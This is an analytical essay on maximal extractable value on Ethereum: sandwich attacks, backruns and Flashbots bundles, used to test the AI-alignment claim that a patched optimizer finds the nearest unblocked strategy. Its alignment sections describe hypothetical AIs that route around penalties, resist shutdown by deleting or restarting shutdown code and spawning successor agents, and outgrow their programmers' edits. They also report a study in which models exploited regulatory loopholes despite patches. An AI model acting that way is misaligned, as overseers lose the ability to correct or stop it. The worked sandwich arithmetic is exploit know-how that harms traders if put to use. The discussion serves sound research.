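# Where MEV extraction went after each countermeasure, and whether it supports the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim

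## How transaction order is turned into profit

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available to anyone who can choose, insert, exclude or time transactions around other people's on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and extend in batches called blocks. Transactions in a block run one after another, so an earlier trade can change the price for a later one. On Ethereum, the blockchain MEV researchers have studied most, miners set the order until September 2022, which is why older papers use the term "miner extractable value".

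Since 2020, designers of exchanges, wallets and blockchains have blocked one form of MEV after another, and traders have often kept extracting it in another form or another place. This history bears on the claim that an optimizer that can no longer use its preferred strategy will find a close substitute. The claim comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Whether the history supports it depends on details of how traders profit from MEV, starting with how an ordinary trade gets into a block.

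### From wallet to block

Someone who wants to swap dollars for ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, normally uses a wallet, an app that writes the transaction, asks for a signature and sends it by a public or private route. The public route leads to the public mempool, a queue of waiting transactions that anyone running an Ethereum node can read. On a private route, an intermediary passes the transaction, without broadcasting it, to the firms that assemble blocks. *Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) explains that the wallet's default setting usually determines the route. MetaMask, a popular wallet, uses a private route by default.

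Private routes now carry most trades on Ethereum. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the public share of swaps fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026. By contrast, *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) reports that just over 98% of the 35 million transactions in its sample appeared in public mempool records. The first paper's figure is the better guide to trades because it covers only swaps, counts a swap as public only if it was seen before its block appeared, and rests on a check of the apparently private swaps against a second archive.

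Searchers, the people and firms whose bots look for MEV, watch whatever part of this traffic they can see. When a bot finds an opportunity, it sends builders a bundle, a list of transactions that runs in the given order or not at all. A builder combines bundles with ordinary transactions into a block and bids to have it published. The bid goes through a relay, an intermediary that checks the block and forwards only the best offer to the proposer, the validator whose turn it is to publish. The proposer signs the block before seeing its contents. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 92.5% of Ethereum blocks were produced this way in December 2025. So in practice the builder decides a trade's position in the block, and it also sees private transactions in full.

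The auction runs about every twelve seconds, and builders may construct up to 5,000 candidate blocks for each one that joins the chain. The same signed order can be a good or bad trade depending on which transactions a builder puts before it. Canidio and Pahari collected about 15,000 candidate blocks from eight minutes of December 3, 2024, and simulated the trades in each. The price hardly varied for half of the swaps, but for 7% of them, at least a third of the simulated prices differed from that swap's average by more than 1%.

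None of this machinery is part of Ethereum's protocol. The Glamsterdam upgrade would add the hand-off between builder and proposer to the protocol, though *Glamsterdam*, the Ethereum website's guide to the upgrade, says the two sides might still choose to use outside relays for some features. The Ethereum Foundation has scheduled the upgrade for the Hoodi test network on December 15, 2026.

Other systems place the power elsewhere. On a rollup, a chain that runs transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum, a sequencer orders everything, usually as a single operator. Solana's software forwards transactions to the next few block producers, and Tron's producers are supposed to go by time of arrival. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of MEV research, give a definition that fits all of them. Take the current state of the ledger, s, and the set of pending transactions, A. Then

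MEV(s, A) = the maximum of profit(s, σ) over every ordering σ of every subset of A.

Potential MEV is the most that anyone could take with perfect information. Realized MEV is what searchers and block producers actually capture, which is less because bots compete, arrive late, fail and pay costs. Nearly all measurements are of realized MEV.

### One sandwich in full

Most of the trades at issue go through an automated market maker (AMM), a contract on the blockchain that holds reserves of two tokens and sets their price by formula. Under the standard formula, the constant-product rule, if the contract holds x of one token and y of the other, every trade must leave the product x · y unchanged. A buyer who pays d of the second token therefore receives x · d / (y + d) of the first. Large purchases get a worse price than small ones, and each purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

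In this example, a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, a token worth one US dollar, so its price is 3,000 USDC per ETH. A trader sends in 30,000 USDC. Ignoring fees for now, the pool pays out 9.90 ETH if no other trade executes first. Because the price may move while the transaction waits, the trader also sets a slippage tolerance, which limits how much worse the price can get before the transaction fails. At 1%, the trade goes through as long as it yields at least 9.802 ETH.

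A searcher who sees this order can carry out a sandwich attack by placing one trade before it (a frontrun) and another after it (a backrun).

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| Attacker buys with 15,000 USDC | 3,015,000 | 995.02 | 4.98 ETH to the attacker |
| Victim buys with 30,000 USDC | 3,045,000 | 985.22 | 9.80 ETH to the victim |
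| Attacker sells the 4.98 ETH | 3,029,701 | 990.20 | 15,299 USDC to the attacker |

The attacker ends with 299 USDC more than it started with and holds no ETH. The victim receives 9.803 ETH instead of 9.901, or 0.098 ETH less. The pool holds 0.098 ETH more and 299 USDC less than it would have without the attack, so the attacker's entire gain comes out of the victim's trade.

Why stop at 15,000? With 20,000 USDC the attacker would push the victim's proceeds down to 9.77 ETH, below the minimum, and the victim's transaction would fail. The attacker would then have bought ETH with nobody behind to raise its price. The largest frontrun that the victim's order survives is about 15,189 USDC, which earns 303. The same calculation for other tolerances gives:

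| Slippage tolerance | Largest frontrun (USDC) | Victim receives (ETH) | Attacker's gain before fees (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,509 | 9.89 | 30 |
| 1% | 15,189 | 9.80 | 303 |
| 5% | 78,323 | 9.41 | 1,514 |

In this pool, the attacker's gain is capped at very nearly the tolerance multiplied by the size of the victim's trade. More generally, *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value I* (2022) and *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) both derive an optimal frontrun that leaves the victim with exactly the stated minimum. But *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) shows that with pool fees, the attacker's profit has a peak, so once the tolerance is loose enough to allow the most profitable frontrun, loosening it further doesn't raise the profit.

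A tolerance close to zero protects a trade from sandwiches, but it also makes the trade fail when the price moves for other reasons. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, modelled this trade-off and wrote an algorithm that sets the tolerance for each trade according to its size and the pool. Most of the publicly broadcast trades they studied could have avoided a sandwich with only a small risk of failure. The constant tolerance that Uniswap, the largest AMM, suggested for all trades at the time did worse than the algorithm in every test they ran.

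### A backrun on its own

Without the attacker's first trade, the trader pays 30,000 USDC, receives the full 9.90 ETH and leaves the pool's price at about 3,060. If ETH still sells for 3,000 elsewhere, a searcher can buy 9.90 ETH there for 29,703 USDC, sell it into the pool for 30,000 and keep 297 before fees. This returns the pool to its original reserves. The trader loses nothing to the searcher, whose trade comes later, because the trader had already paid the 297 USDC by making a large purchase in a pool of this size.

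Arbitrage means buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it is more expensive, whether the two places are pools, exchanges or whole blockchains. Liquidation, the other common backrun, means paying off a loan whose collateral has fallen too far in value and collecting a fee from that collateral. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, a reference page on the Ethereum website, says that arbitrage keeps prices correct across exchanges and that quick liquidation makes sure lenders get their money back, but it calls the effect of sandwiches on users "unequivocally worse".

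MEV totals include both backruns and sandwiches, but only sandwiches worsen the trader's price. The two strategies earn nearly the same sum from the same 30,000 USDC order, so if searchers switch from sandwiching to backrunning, total MEV may hardly change even though users are better off.

### What a sandwich needs

The attacker must see the victim's trade before it runs or, more rarely, guess it accurately. On the rollup Base, Heimbach and colleagues found a bot that attacked three wallets more than 230 times in all. The wallets sold similar amounts of ETH roughly every two minutes, so the bot could predict the next trade without seeing it.

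Next, the searcher has to control the order of trades. The frontrun has to land before the victim's trade and the backrun after it, preferably with no other trade in the same pool between them. Searchers first got these positions by outbidding each other on fees in the public queue, and later by sending bundles. This control is close to perfect for public trades on Ethereum. Heimbach and colleagues found that across 1.79 million sandwiches between July 2023 and June 2026, the attacker's two trades typically sat directly on either side of the victim's.

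Finally, the victim's trade must be large enough to cover the attacker's costs. Suppose the example pool charges 0.3% per trade. The attacker pays this twice, so the victim's purchase has to raise the price by more than 0.6%. A purchase in such a pool raises the price by about twice its share of the USDC reserve, so no frontrun of any size is profitable unless the victim spends more than about 9,000 USDC. In a pool ten times as deep, the threshold is about 90,000 USDC. The attacker also pays network transaction fees, and a tight slippage tolerance can keep the gain below those fees even when the victim's trade is large.

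Each later countermeasure targets one of these conditions but leaves the searcher's goal unchanged. Private submission and encryption hide the trade. Arrival-order rules and batch auctions, which settle many orders together at common prices, remove control over transaction order. A tighter tolerance reduces the gain.

### Loss, profit and payment

Reports of how much MEV "costs" often conflate the victim's loss, the searcher's profit and the searcher's payments to others. In the worked example, the victim's loss and the searcher's gross gain are both about 299 USDC. Pool fees at 0.3% would take around 90 USDC of that gain, and competition from rival searchers who can see the same victim will force the searcher to pay most of the rest to the builder.

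Mizrach and Yoshida describe a case from May 10, 2025, in which a trader spent 0.83 ETH on a token named RATO and received 157.4 million units instead of 167.1 million. That is 5.8% fewer, so the trader's slippage tolerance must have been at least that high. The missing tokens were worth a little under $120 at the price of the attacker's closing sale. The attacker received $128.34, paid $124.03 in costs, and made a profit of $4.32. Nearly all of the cost was the fee on the backrun, which went to the builder.

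The totals for October 2024 follow the same pattern. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that 124,946 sandwiches produced $7.89 million in fees and about $337,000 in net profit for searchers, who therefore kept about four cents of each dollar left after the pools' charges. Victims' losses are much less certain. Their estimate of $11.3 million carries forward a monthly average from 2020 to 2022, when searchers and block producers dealt with each other quite differently, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at most.

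Zhang and colleagues divide a builder's revenue, which is everything that transactions pay it, into the bid it pays to the proposer and the profit left over. The profit is negative when the builder bids more than the block brings in. Much of the money goes to validators through these bids, even if they did not look for any MEV themselves. Mizrach and Yoshida cite an estimate by the data firm EigenPhi that validators received 72% of extracted MEV in January and February 2023.

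How much of the profit searchers keep depends heavily on how many of them can see the victim's trade. Heimbach and colleagues studied private trades that became visible when the network discarded a block already sent out, which gave them something near a natural experiment. Some of these trades then reappeared in the public mempool, where any bot could find them, and fees took 76% of the attackers' gross profit. The others never reappeared, so only bots watching for discarded blocks knew of them, and fees took 11%. The median attack netted one cent in the first group and $37 in the second. Searcher profits can therefore fall because more searchers are competing for the same victims, without the victims losing any less.

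## The nearest-unblocked-strategy claim and what it predicts

The claim comes from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Suppose an agent judges X to be the best thing it can do. Its designers dislike X, so they add a penalty P that they think covers everything in X. Because the agent's goal hasn't changed, its best remaining option may be X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. A patch is a change like P that forbids one observed bad strategy without changing the goal.

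X′ tends to resemble X because most of what made X score well also applies to its neighbours. For example, a searcher who can no longer read the public mempool can still profit as much from a sandwich as before if they can learn of the victim's trade some other way. But a close neighbour may not exist, and if one does, it may do less harm than X.

### An AI told to produce happiness

Arbital's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined over states of the brain. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then the programmers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from the value of any event in which the AI administers heroin to humans. More rounds follow:

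| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the prohibited list | Inventing a drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcibly giving them any psychoactive drug | Building a separate machine to administer heroin |
| Using machines to do it | Paying humans to do it |
| Giving people such drugs against their will by any means | Advertising heroin so that people take it willingly |
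| Persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the garbage again |

The last patch seems to work, but the AI keeps getting more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

In round i, the AI maximizes a utility function Uᵢ and reaches an optimum Xᵢ that people find bad. They add a penalty Pᵢ, giving a new function Uᵢ₊₁ whose optimum looks acceptable among the options the AI knows about at the time. When the AI discovers more options, the optimum moves to Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ by about the minimum needed to avoid Pᵢ.

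So a quiet period after a patch doesn't prove the patch worked. The earliest sandwich Heimbach and colleagues found on Solana dates from August 2023, more than three years after the chain launched, but their data begin only six weeks before that sandwich. The delay also makes the claim hard to disprove, since its defenders can always reply that the substitute hasn't arrived yet. If years pass without one, that has to count against the claim.

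### When a patch should hold

The claim applies only under three conditions. One is that the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever favoured X would also favour X′. Astral Codex Ten's *nicholas decker in hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker likening alignment to aviation safety, where "we patch little problems". The comparison is weak on this point because an aeroplane with a repaired fault doesn't search for another way to crash.

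The domain must also be too rich for designers to list all the relevant neighbours of X. If they forbid the centre square in tic-tac-toe, they can check every other square and be certain that none plays almost the same role. The companion entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily prove that some event in it is impossible. It places chess as a pure game near the simple end of the scale, below even tic-tac-toe played in the real world, because a real player has options beyond the rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some for chess, such as bribing the referees, drugging the opponent or switching pieces while the opponent looks away.

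Finally, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. People can't always identify the best chess move, but they can tell a program exactly which final positions count as wins, so they can improve its search for those positions instead of forbidding one bad move after another. Arbital adds that a very weak chess program might still show the pattern. If its programmers forbade it to keep throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, it might start throwing the queen onto the left edge "for the same strange reasons".

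A commenter on the entry, addressed as Paul, objected that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximize something subject to a few improvised exclusions, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He thought the problem counted against designs with an explicit, directly defined goal but need not affect others. The entry's author replied that Paul's preferred designs would probably end up maximizing something over a rich space too. This dispute hardly matters for MEV, because designers change the rules one at a time and searchers go on maximizing profit.

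Whether MEV meets the other two conditions depends on how much of the system a countermeasure covers. Inside one AMM pool, the formula fixes the result of every ordering, so designers can work out what an attacker could gain from a given trade. But the trade also passes through a wallet, a network and a builder, and searchers have found ways to extract value there, for example through the discarded blocks on Ethereum and the predictable wallets on Base. The claim therefore predicts that a rule can work within the part of the system it fully covers, for instance by giving every trade in a batch the same price, while extraction continues outside it.

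Designers also lack an exact definition of what they want to stop. They can calculate what a known sandwich cost its victim, but fast trading in both directions can leave the same pattern by accident. To exclude such cases, Heimbach and colleagues counted a bot only if it had made at least 100 apparent sandwiches, at least 60% of them were profitable, and they accounted for at least a quarter of its swaps. Thresholds like these are good enough for measurement, but a searcher could stay below them if an exchange used them to decide which bots to ban.

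### Patch resistance and two proposed remedies

Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as "patch-resistant" if most simple solutions would fail and recreate the difficulty somewhere else. Such a problem may still have a solution. For example, early AI researchers wrote logical rules for situations such as a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and they needed more and more special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities directly, handle the same situations compactly.

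Arbital gives two reasons for patch resistance. It is hard to define what people value, as in the happiness example, and some means are useful for almost any goal. Suppose programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more while running. If they penalize the deletion, the AI writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. If they penalize operating after a shutdown, it builds another agent to carry on its work. Seeing other people's trades early is similarly useful in MEV. It helps with both sandwiches and backruns, so when searchers lose one source of this information, they have several reasons to look for another.

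Arbital's preferred remedy is to list what an AI may do instead of listing what it may not do. Its entry *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with an AI that sees five burritos and five other objects and then has to make a burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may well allow poison. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the bad examples might not teach the AI to avoid ricin. A conservative rule is still fairly simple but allows as few things as possible, so it excludes poisons the designers never thought of. The entry warns that a powerful optimizer might still find a dangerous case that such a rule allows.

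Order-flow auctions (OFAs) are a partial example from MEV. They show private trades to searchers and sell the right to backrun them. They accept harmless backruns and reject sandwiches regardless of the bid. But an OFA controls only the bids that pass through it. Heimbach and colleagues found ways searchers could learn enough from an OFA to sandwich the trade by another route.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI could learn from patches as examples. In his illustration, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase and a red one, and the owner adds a patch each time. Armstrong asked whether the robot could infer from these patches that it shouldn't break vases at all. More ambitiously, he hoped an AI could use a varied set of patches to work out prohibitions that nobody had written down. He left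 open whether people could supply enough examples, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate them instead. His later work is on concept extrapolation, which the podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) describes as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to different situations.

Learning the intent behind a rule wouldn't by itself solve the problem in MEV. A searcher already understands what a ban on sandwich attacks is for, and will ignore that purpose if doing so is profitable.

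### Evidence from people

Arbital cites human behaviour in support of the claim. When a law forbids a lucrative practice and people expect no penalty for obeying only its letter, they very often switch to something similar that barely complies. The entry also warns that people obeying the law are "poor analogies for mathematical algorithms". MEV is also evidence about human behaviour, because people write the bots, choose their targets and compete with one another. It can show that substitution happens under profit pressure, but finding out how an AI system responds to a patch requires experiments on AI systems. One such study, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), found that trained models rediscovered real regulatory loopholes, and that patches often changed the wording while leaving the underlying exploit in place.

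The drug trade offers a real-world counterpart to the happiness example. In *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026) counted drug detections in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The drugs included synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and came largely from China. In 2018 China banned 5F-ADB and a small group of related compounds. Detections of these fell from 54 that year to 5 in 2019. Over the same period, detections of three other synthetic cannabinoids rose from 4 to 49, and the total for the class fell only from 87 to 63.

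In 2021 China banned whole families of these compounds by their chemical structure. Detections fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022, which suggests that a broad enough ban can work, though three of the 14 were of compounds outside the ban. Makers also appear to have turned to OXIZIDs, a class with a different chemical core. *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)* places these mainly in the United States, China and Singapore. Rock and colleagues caution that policing, prices and users' preferences may also have contributed to the changes they saw.

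### Six tests for MEV

If the claim holds for MEV, the following should happen after designers block a form of extraction:

1. A substitute appears. It has to start, or clearly grow, after the block.
2. It serves the same goal. Since all MEV is profitable, this means little unless the new profit comes from a similar source, such as the same users' trades.
3. It is close to the old strategy. A searcher who finds a new way to see trades and then sandwiches them as before has changed very little. One who switches to arbitrage between exchanges has changed a lot.
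4. The same actors adopt it.
5. Total harm falls by less than the blocked harm.
6. The cycle repeats, so that blocking the substitute leads to another.

New ways to make money appear in any growing market, so a single profitable new strategy is weak evidence for the claim. A series of close substitutes that each restore part of the harm is much stronger evidence.

If the same address used both strategies, its owner very probably switched. Different addresses are weaker evidence that the actors were different, because one owner may have opened a new wallet. Some attackers on Solana already buy with one wallet and sell with another, and only a transfer of tokens links the two.

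The test of total harm can be put as a number:

displaced share = 1 − (fall in total harm ÷ fall in blocked harm)

The share is 0 if the block removed the harm completely and 1 if all of it came back in other forms. After the 2018 cannabinoid ban, the total fell by 24 and the banned compounds fell by 49, so the share is about 0.5. This assumes the total would have stayed level without the ban. For sandwiches, harm means victims' losses rather than searchers' profits.

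### Three rival explanations

The extraction may have disappeared. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich bots on the rollup Arbitrum or on Monad, a newer chain. But they had only about seven months of data for Monad, and Arbitrum's protection resembles that of Base, where they found 1,889 attacks. They warn that their counts measure what attackers do today, not what is possible.

Growth that would have happened anyway can look like displacement. Rock and colleagues suggest that users of novel stimulants returned to cocaine after a broad British ban in 2016. Cocaine detections rose from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022, but they had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015. Detections of novel stimulants fell by only about 70 a year from their peak, so switching is unlikely to explain most of the rise, even if cocaine is deadlier.

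Backruns raise the same difficulty. In the earlier worked example, the pool ends at about the same price whether or not someone sandwiches the purchase, so the backrun is available in both cases. If sandwiches stop and backruns continue, the profits from those backruns aren't displaced sandwich profits. Only an increase in backrun profits beyond what would otherwise have occurred could count as displacement.

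Designers may also have allowed the substitute on purpose. OFAs are designed to let searchers backrun private trades in return for giving users part of the proceeds. A searcher who moves from sandwiching to bidding in an OFA may be the same actor, profiting from the same trades soon after the countermeasure, and would pass several of the tests. But if the user gets the full price and a rebate, the countermeasure has done what its designers intended.

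## 2014 to 2022: bidding moves from the public queue to private bundles

In 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, a Reddit user called pmcgoohan read its draft design and described frontrunning, in which a miner could trade around other people's orders for "an immediate profit", according to *The History of MEV*, a thread on X. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied with a possible solution, and researchers later proposed commit-reveal schemes, which hide a trade until its position is final. But Ethereum launched with pending trades visible to everyone, and bots began competing for position in the public queue.

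### Bidding in public

The sender of an Ethereum transaction offers a price per unit of gas, a measure of the computing work the transaction requires. Miners usually sorted waiting transactions by this price, so a higher offer bought an earlier place in the block. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) called the resulting bidding contests priority gas auctions and followed one of them bid by bid.

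On November 15, 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the token from another seller and sell it to this buyer in a single transaction, for revenue of 0.79 ETH, or about $267. Two bots detected this opportunity. Prices in the table are in gwei, billionths of an ETH.

| Seconds elapsed | Bot | Gas price bid | Result |
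|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A | 25.10 | replaced |
| 1.59 | B | 25.00 | replaced |
| 1.62 | B | 28.75 | replaced |
| 1.68 | A | 28.81 | replaced |
| 4.9 | A | 134.02 | wins the trade |
| 5.6 | B | 133.76 | enters the block and fails |
| 13.8 | B | 8,856.24 | too late |

To raise its bid, a bot sent the same transaction again with the same serial number and a higher price. Only one transaction with that serial number could enter the chain, so the bot paid nothing for the earlier versions. The most common Ethereum software forwarded a replacement only if its price was at least 12.5% higher than the bot's previous bid.

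The miner took A's bid of 134.02, which cost A about $5. It also included B's bid of 133.76, but the offer had already gone, so B's trade failed and B still paid about $1.50. Neither bot had detected that the contest was over, and both kept bidding for another eight seconds. At the final price, a transaction like A's would have cost about 1 ETH, more than the trade was worth. Bidding that much can still be rational because a loser pays part of its last bid anyway, so it can bid up to the value of the prize plus the cost of losing.

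These auctions congested Ethereum. The bots sent 85 bids for this one trade, which other computers on the network had to receive and forward, and the failed bid took up block space that another user could have paid for. Bots could bid for a higher place in the block but not for an exact position next to another trade, so some sent many copies of a transaction to improve their chances.

Daian and colleagues ran six monitoring nodes for nine months and combined their records with the chain's history. They found at least $6 million in revenue from this one type of risk-free arbitrage. The winning bot typically kept 65% of the revenue, partly because many opportunities attracted only one bot. Where bots did compete, they came to raise their bids by 12.5% or 15% at a time, close to the minimum raise allowed. Daian and colleagues explained this as tacit cooperation. Each raise transfers profit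 to the miner, so both bots gain by raising slowly, and if one breaks the pattern, the other can punish it by immediately bidding the opportunity's full value.

The truce depends on each bidder seeing the other's bids. In the same paper, Daian and colleagues worked out that two equal rivals who could each make only one secret bid would offer almost the entire value of the trade, since anyone who offered less would lose to a rival offering slightly more. Two years later, Ethereum's searchers were bidding in an auction of this kind.

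### A sealed auction with no charge for losing

*Flashbots* (Gosselin, 2020) introduced the organisation that built the private bundle system. Flashbots wanted to reduce the congestion MEV caused on Ethereum and the danger that miners would rewrite the chain to compete for it. It planned to do this by creating a "permissionless, transparent, and fair ecosystem for MEV extraction". It estimated that removing inefficient extraction would let Ethereum process at least 2.4% more transactions. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022) lists three goals for Flashbots, which were to measure MEV in the open, let anyone take part in it, and spread the profits more widely. Stopping extraction was not among its goals.

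The auction opened in early 2021 and worked as follows:

1. A searcher finds an opportunity in the public mempool and puts the necessary transactions into a bundle, along with a payment to the miner.
2. The searcher sends the bundle to a relay, which Flashbots runs, instead of broadcasting it.
3. The relay discards invalid bundles and forwards the rest to miners that Flashbots has approved.
4. The miner picks the most profitable bundles and puts them at the top of its block.

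Searchers couldn't see each other's bids. Losing bundles never reached the chain, so they took up no block space and cost their senders nothing. The relay therefore had to filter bundles to stop people from flooding miners with worthless ones. Miners could read every bundle and might have copied the trades for themselves, so Flashbots threatened to ban any miner that altered a bundle.

### An attack that can't be half finished

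Before bundles, a sandwich attacker had to send two public transactions, one offering a slightly higher gas price than the victim's and the other a slightly lower one. Another bot might outbid the first transaction or trade between the two, and the victim's transaction might fail.

Piet, Fairoze and Weaver (2022), in *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines*, found an attack in February 2022 that shows this last risk. A trader tried to spend 59.4 ETH on a token called LOOKS. A bot bought 34.7 ETH worth of it first, which moved the price so far that the trader's transaction failed. The bot then had to sell without the price rise that the trader's purchase would have caused, and it lost 0.43 ETH, about $1,300.

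A bundle removes this risk. The searcher copies the victim's signed transaction from the public mempool and puts it between the two attacking trades, and the miner must execute all three in that order or none of them. If the victim's trade would fail, the attack doesn't happen and the searcher pays nothing. The same guarantee is useful for harmless trades, such as multi-step arbitrage, but the design didn't limit bundles to those. Flashbots' *FRP-34*, a later post on the organisation's forum, conceded that early tools of this type allowed "arbitrary types of exploitation" of pending public trades.

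Losses became rarer. Piet and colleagues found that about 2% of extractions lost money. Flashbots carried 86.6% of all extractions but only 43.9% of the loss-making ones, so roughly 1% of extractions inside Flashbots lost money, compared with 8% outside it. Weintraub and colleagues found a similar loss rate, 1.58%, among 485,680 sandwiches sent through Flashbots, and attributed those losses to faulty code in the searchers' own contracts.

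### Who moved and who profited

Miners joined within months. Weintraub and colleagues estimated that participating miners had 61.7% of Ethereum's computing power in March 2021, 97.6% in May and 99.9% by February 2022. They counted a miner as participating in any month when it produced at least one block containing a bundle. The share of blocks containing bundles was much lower, peaking at 60.6% in July 2021, since a participating miner might not receive a bundle worth including in every block.

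To find out how much extraction had left the public mempool, Weintraub and colleagues recorded public transactions for several months and compared them with what appeared on the chain. Between November 23, 2021 and March 23, 2022 they found 99,928 sandwiches:

| Route of the attacker's trades | Sandwiches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | 81,089 | 81.1% |
| Other private channels | 13,238 | 13.2% |
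| Public mempool | 5,601 | 5.6% |

The victims' trades were still public. Only the attackers had moved.

Piet and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They traced all token transfers in each block for 12 days in February 2022 and searched for profitable loops of trades through several currencies. They found 29,571 extractions worth about $6.4 million, of which sandwiches made up 63%. Only about 2% of transactions were private, but searchers and miners collected 87.6% of MEV through them.

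In Piet and colleagues' data, miners received 65.9% of all MEV profit and 72.5% of the profit from sandwiches. Weintraub and colleagues found that miners averaged 0.125 ETH in profit per sandwich with Flashbots and 0.048 ETH without it, while searchers averaged 0.02 ETH with it and 0.13 ETH without it. The auction therefore did badly on its third goal, because although more people could extract MEV, they had to hand over most of what they extracted to miners.

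Piet and colleagues suspected that miners were running many of the bots, because payments to miners clustered near 98% of the profit and the same contracts appeared in blocks from different mining pools. They called their classification speculative, and the evidence for it is weak because independent searchers should also bid close to the full value in a sealed auction, as Daian and colleagues had shown, and would send their bundles to every miner. Weintraub and colleagues did find two accounts that each had private sandwiches outside Flashbots in only one miner's blocks, but these made up 151 of nearly 100,000 attacks.

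### Why searchers used it anyway

Weintraub and colleagues concluded that most searchers had no rational reason to keep sandwiching through Flashbots, where they earned so much less. But searchers who stayed in the public mempool wouldn't have kept their old profits either, because rivals using bundles would have gone first.

Capponi, Jia and Wang model this choice in *Do Private Transaction Pools Mitigate Frontrunning Risk?* Some fraction of block producers joins a private pool, and a user chooses whether to send a trade publicly or privately. Being frontrun would cost her c. If she goes public, two attackers may spot her trade and compete for it. In equilibrium, both attackers send their orders by both routes, because the private route gives them priority with producers who have joined the pool and the public route reaches the rest. Each bids the full amount c in the private auction. Both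 would be better off if neither used the private route, but neither can risk leaving it to the other.

Their data fit this part of the model well. Attackers' fees came to about 30% of revenue before Flashbots opened, and afterwards to about 31% for attacks in the public mempool and 75% for attacks through Flashbots. *Maximal extractable value and allocative inefficiencies in public blockchains* (Capponi, Jia and Wang, 2025), a later version of the work, reports that the private figure converges towards 100%. That agrees with Mizrach and Yoshida's finding that searchers kept roughly four cents on the dollar in October 2024.

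The model also suggests that frontrunning survived because producers receive part of the attackers' profit as fees. A user who trades privately has to wait for a producer who has joined the private pool. If enough producers join, the wait is short, so she uses the pool and the attackers have nobody to attack. Producers would then lose their share of the profit, so some may stay out unless frontrunning is so costly that she would otherwise not trade at all. If they stay out, the private route remains slow and she keeps trading in public. Capponi and colleagues show that she could get them to join by promising a payment larger than the MEV they would give up but smaller than c.

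This explanation doesn't fit early 2022 very well. Capponi and colleagues measured adoption by the share of blocks containing Flashbots transactions, which averaged about 35% up to July 2021, so they may have counted some participating miners as holdouts. Weintraub and colleagues estimate that almost no holdouts were left by February 2022, yet attackers were still finding hundreds of public trades a day to sandwich. More likely, users kept trading publicly because the private route took more effort. In mid-2023, 60% of swaps still went through the public mempool, even though services by then let ordinary users submit trades privately.

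### From miners to builders

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who deposit ETH and take turns proposing blocks. The 2021 auction did not suit this system. The design proposal *MEV-SGX* pointed out that the auction relied on Flashbots to vet every miner. The auction also relied on miners not to steal from bundles they could read. Vetting and trusting miners was manageable when at most 55 of them produced Flashbots blocks in any month, but Ethereum now had hundreds of thousands of validators, and anyone with the deposit could run one.

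The replacement was proposer-builder separation, the division of work between builders and validators that still produces most Ethereum blocks. Validators take part by running MEV-Boost, a program from Flashbots. They sign only the block's header, a short summary that fixes the contents without revealing them. To take the MEV for itself after seeing the full block, a validator would have to sign a second block for the same turn, which Ethereum punishes by confiscating part of the validator's deposit.

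Builders now ordered transactions, so users and searchers had to trust them instead of validators. A second sealed auction was added to the first, so searchers bid to builders and builders bid to validators. Daian and colleagues had expected sealed bidding to become normal under such a system, because everyone knows in advance who will propose the next block and when.

Little changed for sandwich attackers. The bundle still guaranteed the order of the three trades, and every Ethereum sandwich Heimbach and colleagues counted happened under the new arrangement.

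### A channel built for the purpose

The move to private bundles easily passes some of the six tests for displacement. A new form of extraction appeared within weeks of the auction's opening, took money from the same public trades, and differed from the old form only in how the attacker's transactions reached the miner. It is less clear whether the same people adopted it, since monthly counts of searchers don't show which of them had bid in public before.

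Flashbots built searchers a new channel without blocking anything, so they didn't have to look for a gap in a rule. They left the public mempool, which stayed open to bidders, because bundles worked better. According to Weintraub and colleagues, the reasoning was that extraction would happen anyway, so it might as well happen in a less damaging way. That is close to the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim. But Flashbots assumed that a ban would fail and didn't try one, so what followed can't show whether it would have.

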